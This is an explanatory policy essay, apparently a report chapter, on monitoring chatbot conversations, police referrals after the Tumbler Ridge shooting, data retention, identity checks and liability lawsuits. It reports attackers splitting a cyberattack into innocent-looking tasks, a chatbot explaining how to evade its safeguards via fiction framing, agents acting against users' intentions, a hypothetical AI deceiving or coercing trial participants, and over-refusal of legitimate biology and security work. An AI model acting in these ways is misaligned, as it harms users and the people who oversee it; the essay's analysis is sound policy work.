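One part of the ruling could affect people unconnected to the shooting. The US Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, and Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. That doesn't settle the question for other cases, but if courts later decide that chatbots fall outside the Act, a chat about a divorce may have less protection than an email about it.

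### What each step requires

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps the company takes from a suspicious message to a call to the police. The last column of the table lists the information each step is likely to need.

| Step | What OpenAI does | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Programs scan content and behaviour for signs of a violation | Every message, and earlier ones if the pattern develops slowly |
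| Human review | Trained staff judge the flagged activity in context | Readable text of the conversation and the account's history |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and tries to block new ones | Details that identify the same person later |
| Appeal | Staff check the decision if the user objects | The evidence for the ban |
| Referral | Investigators assess the risk and may notify police | The user's identity or location, and enough text to explain the danger |

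Only the first step could work without storing messages, because a program could check each message and then delete it. This would catch only messages that are alarming by themselves. A question about a school's opening hours looks harmless unless the reviewer can also see last week's messages about hating the people inside. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to detect such patterns within long conversations and across separate ones.

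Catching banned users who return is especially hard to reconcile with privacy, because the company has to keep data about people whose accounts it has closed. A name alone is a poor identifier, since anyone can enter a false one. Phone numbers, payment details and device information work better, but they make the record more revealing and more valuable to a thief.

### Scams, propaganda and cyberattacks

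The same logs help companies detect organised misuse. In February 2026 OpenAI reported closing a group of accounts that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Sophia (2026). Other accounts posed as law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud. A reviewer who saw only one advertisement for a dating site would have little evidence of fraud, but the connections between accounts can reveal the scheme.

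Propaganda leaves similar traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute whose website contained copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

The best-known cyber case is more serious. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks, so checking each request separately could easily miss the attack. Logs could also expose a request about a pathogen that had been split up this way, but for biological weapons this is inferred from similar cases, not measured.

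Monitoring conversations therefore plausibly helps reduce both catastrophic risk and present harms, but almost all the evidence comes from the companies, which can count only the operations they found.

### The costs for ordinary users

A mistaken report can send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime story or venting about a bully. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Real plans for violence are rare, so a lower threshold for reporting users to police is likely to add many needless reports for each useful one. Mike Zajko, a sociologist quoted by BetaKit, doubts that police have the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, especially when the user has mental health problems.

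Monitoring will stop some people from asking for help. New parents quite often have unwanted thoughts of harming their baby, which horrify them and seldom lead to violence. A mother with such thoughts might benefit greatly from learning that the problem is common and treatable, but she may not ask if she thinks a stranger may read her question and call the authorities. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the public learned in 2013 of mass surveillance by the NSA. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but a conversation with a chatbot is often more personal than an encyclopedia search.

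Telling users about the monitoring could make them more cautious still. After a separate investigation of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, Canadian regulators announced in May 2026 that the company would tell users it may review their chats and advise them not to share sensitive information (paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026)). People are entitled to know that their chats may be reviewed, but the advice is hard to follow for someone who wants help with a sensitive problem.

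Stored conversations can also leak. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Even a title can harm someone if it mentions an abortion or a bankruptcy, and a theft of the full text would be far worse.

### Government requests and OpenAI's own referrals

Governments can also demand user data, whether or not the company has noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI publishes the number of requests every six months on its *Trust & transparency* page.

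| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Of these, led to disclosure | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content: name, email address, payment details | 224 | 146 | 620 | 2.8 times |
| Content: what the user typed or uploaded, and the answers | 75 | 62 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| Emergency: danger of death or serious injury | 10 | 1 | 28 | 2.8 times |

The total rose from 309 to 794. Part of the increase may come from user growth, and part from police learning that chatbots hold useful evidence. With hundreds of millions of users, the chance that any one of them is the subject of a request remains tiny. The table leaves out secret national security demands, which American law lets OpenAI report only as a range (0 to 249 for late 2025).

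OpenAI's refusals are mildly reassuring. In late 2025 it disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests, 65% of non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. These counts don't show whether the emergency figure is low because OpenAI was protecting users from weak claims of urgency or because it was too slow to help in real emergencies.

OpenAI also refers cases to the police on its own initiative. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In the first half of the year, governments made an average of 73 requests a quarter for the content of users' chats. OpenAI therefore seems to refer more cases to the police than it receives through these requests. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and one request may cover several accounts.

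Reports of child sexual abuse are far more common. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, to an American clearing house that passes them on to the police. Several reports can concern the same user or the same image. American law already requires companies to report such material when they find it. But an image of abuse is evidence of a past crime, whereas a reviewer who reads an angry message has to predict what its author will do.

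### Whether the law should require referrals

Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation soon after the shooting. The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, later said that Parliament might consider when organisations must disclose risks to the authorities.

Michael Geist, a professor of internet law, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Since most writing now passes through some company's computers, a duty to report disturbing but legal messages could eventually cover nearly everything people write. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state. Police normally need a warrant to search a person's private messages. If the law made companies search them and report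 what they found, the police would get much of the same information without one.

The families can answer that OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's messages, after the company's software flagged her, and had been worried enough to ban her. By then she had lost most of her privacy, and this had protected nobody in Tumbler Ridge. The ban may have made her harder to watch, because she continued on an account that OpenAI had not connected with her. In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Edelson PC, a law firm that has brought other death cases against OpenAI, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* how many similar situations the company has known about.

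Both arguments are good, but they concern different duties. Geist's argument is persuasive against making companies search more conversations or report every disturbing one. It is weaker against requiring them to report a case that trained staff have already judged to be a serious danger. California has long expected psychotherapists to act when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, and therapy has continued there despite this exception to confidentiality. A similar rule for chatbots might not have covered Van Rootselaar, though, because OpenAI's reviewers did not see a credible plan. To catch cases like hers, the law would have to adopt something like OpenAI's looser criteria, which would increase the number of mistaken reports.

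A duty limited to what staff discover would also give companies a reason to look less closely. Geist would start with transparency about the companies' standards, with legislation if they refuse. This is sensible, because lawmakers will struggle to set a good threshold while nobody outside the companies knows how the existing thresholds perform.

### How long companies keep conversations

Retention rules determine how much a reviewer, a thief or a court can find. In late 2025 the rules for three widely used consumer chatbots were roughly as follows:

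| Company | Ordinary chats | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | When security or the law requires it |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for chats the user lets it train on; up to 2 years for chats flagged as breaking its rules |
| Google | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

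The exceptions to deletion matter most here because the conversations that staff read are often the most sensitive. Google kept those conversations even if the user deleted them. A court can also override a company's promise to delete chats. From May to September 2025, an order in a copyright case brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, although those users had no part in the dispute.

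Some business customers can arrange for a developer to keep none of their text. This suits a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes. It is riskier with the strongest models, because an attacker who took over such an account would leave no record. A developer could require a few weeks of storage only for those models and still offer zero retention for weaker ones. The hospital would then have to accept either the storage or a weaker model.

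### Less intrusive ways to monitor

Companies can study groups of conversations without showing analysts the individual ones. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
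4. The system discards groups with too few users, so that a description can't give away one person.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked acceptable by itself. Clio might also find scams like the dating one. But the last step would hide a lone teenager planning a shooting, because the system is designed to hide individuals. Once analysts find a suspicious group, somebody still has to identify its accounts before the company can close them. Aggregate analysis can't replace referrals, but it could replace much of the routine reading of conversations about scams and spam.

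Deleting conversations quickly limits what leaks, lawsuits and intruders can expose, even when nobody foresaw the threat. But it also erases patterns that develop slowly, and it can destroy evidence that victims need. If OpenAI had deleted each of Van Rootselaar's conversations after a month, it could have given the police much less, and her victims' families might never have learned what ChatGPT told her. The best compromise is probably to delete ordinary chats quickly and keep flagged ones longer, in a separate store that few employees can open. How well this works depends on how reliably the software flags dangerous conversations, because any it missed would be deleted with the rest.

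There are also milder responses than calling the police. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats that fixate on violence, and that repeated cases might lead to a temporary account pause. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), parents who have linked accounts with their teenager also get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. A parent can often judge better than a police officer whether a child is joking. But the alert reaches only families with linked accounts, and some teenagers have good reason to fear their parents' reaction.

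Independent reviewers could check the referrals, but they would usually have to do so afterwards, because waiting for their approval would be dangerous when an attack may be hours away. At two hours each, 200 referrals would take 400 hours to review, less than one full-time employee works in a quarter. The reviewers should also examine cases that the company decided not to refer, because that was the error in Van Rootselaar's case. If staff rejected 5,000 serious cases in a quarter and the reviewers disagreed with two decisions in a random sample of 100, there would probably be around 100 doubtful decisions in total, though with so small a sample the true number could easily be a few times higher or lower.

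Publishing counts is the easiest improvement. OpenAI plans to release its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, with anonymised examples and what it calls relevant data. The number of referrals is nearly useless on its own, since 200 referrals could include 150 people preparing an attack or only two. The report would be much more informative if it gave the number of accounts at each step from flag to referral, the share of bans that users overturned on appeal, and what the police found. The police may not always tell OpenAI the outcome, so a law on referrals could usefully require them to say at least whether they found a real threat, found none, or could not tell.

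## Identity checks for users of AI models and computing power

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT but missed her second account. If it had asked every user for a passport, it might have linked the two accounts, but it would also have collected the passports of hundreds of millions of people who planned no violence. A know-your-customer rule requires a company to verify a customer's identity before providing a service. Banks have long had to follow such rules, which are meant to prevent money laundering.

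Cloud providers may have to check who rents their computers, AI companies verify professionals who want help with risky work, and age checks are meant to protect children.

| | Renting computing power (US proposal of 2024) | Sensitive model capabilities | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, address, payment details, email, phone number, IP addresses | Government photo ID, often a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Live selfie, government ID or both |
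| Holder | The cloud provider | Persona, an identity-checking company | Persona |
| Storage | At least two years after the customer last uses or closes the account | Up to three years for face-scan data; Anthropic gives no period for IDs | Up to seven days |
| Harm to prevent | Cyberattacks, espionage, training of dangerous models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Children meeting sexual, violent or otherwise harmful material |

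### Checks on who rents computing power

Someone who can't buy advanced chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The department said that foreign hackers had used American cloud services to steal trade secrets and sensitive data, to spy and to threaten critical infrastructure (quoted in Friedman, *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*, 2024). The proposal therefore addressed some present harms as well as catastrophic ones.

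Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty covered cases where providers were aware of a high probability of this, so they could not have avoided it by choosing not to investigate. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that the government could have barred individuals or whole countries from American cloud services.

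Unlike the reporting duty, the identity check was not limited to large models. It would have required a student in Nairobi to identify herself to rent a small web server, but would not have required the same of an American who rented a thousand chips.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted. The proposal was based partly on President Biden's since-revoked AI order, but the identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

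A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule aims to stop such companies from renting, in a third country, chips they couldn't import.

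A data centre in Malaysia will therefore need to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, but it won't need anyone's passport, so the rule has almost no effect on ordinary people's privacy. The rule also does little to stop a criminal group based in a country that isn't under the embargo, and the data centre can't tell from a company's ownership what it is training.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

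In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID in return for access to its advanced models (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025)). Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that Anthropic later introduced checks for what it called a "small number of cases". By late 2026, both companies offered looser cybersecurity filters to people who verified their identity.

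| Tier | Applicants | Main requirements | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: ID check, paid plan, hardware security key | Defence, such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, possibly a selfie; security controls for organisations | Defence, including confirming that a flaw is real |
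| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Staff background checks, evidence of past testing | Authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review in collaboration with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |

A hardware key is a small device that the user connects when logging in. It makes a verified account much harder to steal. Without one, a criminal could buy a stolen password instead of passing the identity check. OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

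Professionals who pass identity checks get very different amounts of help depending on their type of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a special model available only through Red access, completed 95.0%. Much of that difference comes from training the special model to refuse less, so identity checks alone would not produce it. The test is also a poor measure of Blue access, which is meant for defensive work.

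A more serious limitation of Blue is that OpenAI still applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users. A freelance defender who hands over a passport and buys a hardware key therefore gets the same refusals from the newest models as everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives individuals more access, since its lowest tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions.

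Verified users usually have to share more than an ID. Anthropic requires most of them to let it store their conversations, and OpenAI's approval doesn't exempt them from storage. A security tester's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network. A hospital that hires the tester gets better protection against attackers but depends on the AI company to keep those details secret.

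An identity check establishes who a user is but not what they intend to do. It can still deter misuse, because verified users risk their reputation and job, and it makes a ban harder to evade. Neither company's description of its programme gives figures on attacks prevented or misuse by verified users. OpenAI also found a technical problem in its own checks, which led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts and ask the users to reapply.

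### People who can't get verified

Some people fail identity checks because of their documents. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI accepts only physical IDs from supported countries, and refuses temporary paper licences and digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a consultant who works for two small charities can't verify both. Staff can't override a rejection or explain it in detail. Users in *Organization Verification Policy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, could not work out whether OpenAI would accept a Russian document from someone living outside Russia. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from most countries and offers a form for people whose checks fail.

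A valid identity document may not be enough to get access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether local law could force an organisation to share its access, and whether someone might divert the capabilities. These concerns are sensible for a model that can break into networks, but acting on them can exclude a hospital's security team because of its country's government, even though criminals attack hospitals there too.

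Access rules hinder independent researchers most in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications only from organisations, and its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model with the same restriction. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another forum discussion, a virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has none. The system blocked the virologist's question about whether infected cells change in acidity. A doctoral student in the United States had already given OpenAI an ID but couldn't apply for the biology programme as an individual, and reported that the restrictions limited half of their work.

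These complaints don't show how many researchers have the problem, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some. Anthropic offers a discounted plan to laboratories whose head it has verified, but it still blocks professional biology questions on its Fable models. In September it announced a separate biology programme developed with the US government.

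Identity data can also help a government exclude people. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't separate users by nationality in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. If Anthropic had had every user's passport details, Americans could have kept using the model, but it would also have been much easier for the government to exclude everyone else.

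### Age checks

OpenAI tries to avoid asking most ChatGPT users for documents. Instead, the system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general topics of conversation, the time of day and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Users judged to be under 18 get a version that limits graphic violence, sexual roleplay and material that promotes extreme dieting. An adult whom the system misjudges can send a selfie or an ID to the identity-checking company Persona, which deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

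OpenAI's approach is much less intrusive than collecting everyone's passport, but it involves analysing users' behaviour to guess their age. If ChatGPT has 700 million adult users and mistakes even 1% of them for minors, 7 million adults have to choose between the teenagers' version and an identity check. On its page, OpenAI acknowledges mistakes but gives no error rate. Some misjudged adults have said they would rather cancel their subscriptions than send a selfie, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

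In some places the law leaves less choice. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that users in Italy can lose access to their accounts if they miss a verification deadline. But in April 2026 Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed an age verification bill because of the privacy risks, as ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports.

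### The Discord breach

Evers had a recent breach to worry about. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen photos of users' identity documents. Discord said about 70,000 users were affected, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos (SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*). Cyber Daily quotes a researcher's figure of 2,185,151 photos, or about 31 for each of the 70,000 affected users. That ratio is hard to believe, so either Discord's count is too low or the larger figure includes many photos that aren't of identity documents.

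Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The photos came from appeals about users' ages, so many of the victims were probably adults trying to correct a mistake. ChatGPT users whose age the system misjudges are in a similar position. Unlike a stolen password, a date of birth can't be changed. An identity check meant to prevent harm can also cause fraud, because a photo of a real passport is useful to the scammers who already use AI to forge documents.

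### Cheaper ways to check

Outside verifiers reduce the number of companies that hold a user's identity document. The IDs and selfies from Anthropic's checks are kept on Persona's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic's staff can view the records there when they need to, for example during an appeal. But a single verifier that serves ChatGPT, Claude and the game platform Roblox is an attractive target for hackers, and Discord's breach happened at an outside company.

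How long the verifier keeps the data may matter more than who the verifier is. At 10,000 checks a day, a company that deletes everything after seven days holds at most about 70,000 people's documents, while one that keeps everything for three years holds nearly 11 million. Persona's policy allows it to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last contact with it, according to *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Since Persona can delete the selfies from age checks within a week, the companies should have to explain why other checks need longer.

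A better way to check age is to let users prove they are old enough without giving their names. A government could put on a citizen's phone a signed statement that the holder is over 18, and a website could verify the signature without seeing anything else. Some mobile driver's licences can already work like this, but OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse them for identity checks.

Professional access is harder because the company also wants to keep out people it has banned. A university or professional body could confirm that someone is a working virologist and issue a code that is the same each time that person applies to Anthropic but different at OpenAI. Anthropic could then ban the code without knowing the person's name. If the person seemed to be planning an attack, the police would have to get the name from whoever issued the code. This would also help the virologist in Taiwan, whose university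 can vouch for its staff even if it can't afford an institutional account.

Checking only the largest customers works well for computing power. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at half its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs over $11 million, so a check at this level would affect few companies and hardly any private individuals. A customer might avoid the check by splitting the job among several providers, and the threshold would miss someone who used a few chips to retrain a downloaded model until it stopped refusing harmful requests. But the check would burden the public so little that it would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a little harm.

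The same approach fails for chatbots, because someone seeking help with a weapon can send far fewer messages than a novelist does. It makes more sense to require ID only for the riskiest capabilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do. Requiring it from every chatbot user would burden far more people. OpenAI's systems already had about 800 million users in April 2025. If only 1% of them lacked an accepted document, the rule would shut out 8 million people, and the other 792 million would have to trust someone with a copy of their ID.

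## Liability lawsuits as a pressure against both kinds of harm

Identity checks keep out some dangerous users, but people will still get hurt, and tort law lets them sue whoever caused the injury. Having to pay for some injuries gives a company a reason to prevent them, though the company can usually choose which safeguards to install. Chatbot makers already face this pressure from lawsuits over suicides and a mass shooting. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend it to catastrophes, which is harder because no company could pay for the damage.

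### How a lawsuit changes a company's precautions

Most injury claims against chatbot makers rely on negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a real loss. A good outside audit could help the company show that it was careful. In a product liability case, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective, for example because it had a dangerous design or lacked a warning. For some defects, the company has to pay even if it was careful.

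Causation is often the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff generally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the company's failure, but many people who die by suicide had other serious problems that could have led to their deaths anyway. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for losses such as medical bills, lost income and suffering. If the company acted maliciously or recklessly, the court may add punitive damages.

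Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year and a court would award each family $10 million. If every family sues and wins, the company pays $100 million a year. A $20 million system that prevents half the deaths would then save the company $50 million, for a net gain of $30 million. But if only one family in ten wins, the system saves $5 million, for a net loss of $15 million. Lawsuits therefore put the most pressure on companies when victims know what happened and can prove it. A parent who finds the chat log on a dead child's phone is in a much better position to sue than a job applicant who never sees the score that led to a rejection.

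### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent chatbot case concerned Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots based on characters from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia alleged the app lacked proper safeguards and didn't respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm.

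The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit. It pointed to earlier lawsuits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Courthouse News' headline, *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025), overstates the ruling, since she had only declined to accept the defence at that stage. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises even this narrower ruling.

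Conway also held that the app could count as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that she let the claims against Google proceed because Google had allegedly helped develop the underlying technology and supplied cloud computing. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. If other courts follow it, developers of frontier models may be liable for harm done by apps that other companies build on those models.

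A defect will often be hard to distinguish from an idea. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a chatbot's declaration of love is both a result of design and a form of expression. Courts also disagree about what counts as a product. A California judge had earlier ruled that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims against them continue.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen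 the case for good cause. The families avoided a long trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling.

### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They say ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible, and argued in court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is true, it may also have given him harmful advice. A jury would then have to decide how much the advice contributed to his death.

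Many similar suits followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. Many of these are now grouped in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, a Californian procedure that puts related cases from different courts before one judge. The families therefore don't have to argue the same points repeatedly. Grouping the cases also raises the stakes for OpenAI, because one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many of the claims at once.

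In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, citing suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also cite agents that act against users' intentions, relying in part on OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. These suits come closest to using one legal tool against both kinds of harm. A claim about misleading statements also avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused one person's death.

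The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't report the killer's chats to the police. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in California, and that students and teachers added 30 in September. British Columbia is suing too. Its premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

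OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits because it says they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools. This is a reasonable point, but the choice of court could also affect how much OpenAI pays. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, now at somewhat more than C$400,000 per person, while California has no general cap of this kind.

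To win on the failure-to-report claim, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the police would have prevented the attack. The claims about ChatGPT's answers don't depend on this, but the plaintiffs would still have to link those answers to the attack. The judge called the chatbot's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a central issue. The Canadian Press also cites a Mother Jones report that the chatbot explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction.

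If plaintiffs win lawsuits over a company's failure to report a threat, companies could start reporting too many users, since they could owe millions for a missed threat but almost nothing for a mistaken report. Courts could reduce this problem by letting people sue over careless reports.

### What changed after the lawsuits

Both companies added protections for teenagers. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued.

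This sequence suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, but doesn't prove it. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children, and the deaths had brought both companies bad publicity. The effect of the lawsuits would be hard to isolate, because companies that haven't been sued read about the same cases and may change their products too. It is also unclear whether the changes prevented any deaths. The families' lawyers worried that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot could itself do harm.

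### Damage too large for any company to pay

The threat of a lawsuit weakens when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

$10 trillion / 10,000 = $1 billion.

A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected payout is only

$100 billion / 10,000 = $10 million.

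A safeguard that halves the chance of catastrophe is then worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the developer. If the safeguard costs $50 million, a developer that cares only about money won't install it. Weil makes the same point in an essay for Noema, using the example of an accident that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, a worse accident costs it nothing more.

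In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies the need to prove negligence as a second obstacle. The plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, refraining from building the system doesn't count. There may be no other known precaution that would have worked. Weil therefore proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

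Strict liability alone doesn't make a bankrupt company pay. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages after a near miss, a smaller accident that a court can deal with and that has the same underlying cause as a possible catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries, which also show that the system would harm people to complete a task. That behavior might have had far worse results in another setting.

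In the example with the $100 billion developer, the missing incentive is $1 billion minus $10 million, or $990 million. If the same release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $9.9 billion would supply that incentive, because a tenth of $9.9 billion is $990 million.

### Weil's formula for punitive damages

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one plaintiff's share:

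S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, which is $990 million here. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the release could have been expected to cause. EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how much precautions reduce the catastrophic risk relative to how much they reduce an expected injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all compensable injuries from the release.

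Suppose the near miss does $100 million of damage to one plaintiff, and the two elasticities are equal. Since the chance of a near miss was 1 in 10, CT is $10 million, and

S = $990 million × (100 / 10) × 1 = $9.9 billion.

Weil's explanation of CT is inconsistent. He defines it as expected harm, but then says that courts could estimate the harm the system actually did. By that second measure, CT would be $100 million and the award only $990 million. Because the chance of a near miss is 1 in 10, the award would add $99 million to the expected payout, a tenth of what is missing. Courts would have to use expected harm for the proposal to work.

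The award must also depend on the developer's own risk. If the developer installs the $50 million safeguard and halves the chance of catastrophe, N halves and so does the award. The total expected payout falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so the safeguard is now easily worth its cost. A fixed penalty of $9.9 billion per near miss would encourage the developer to prevent near misses, but not catastrophes that arise in other ways.

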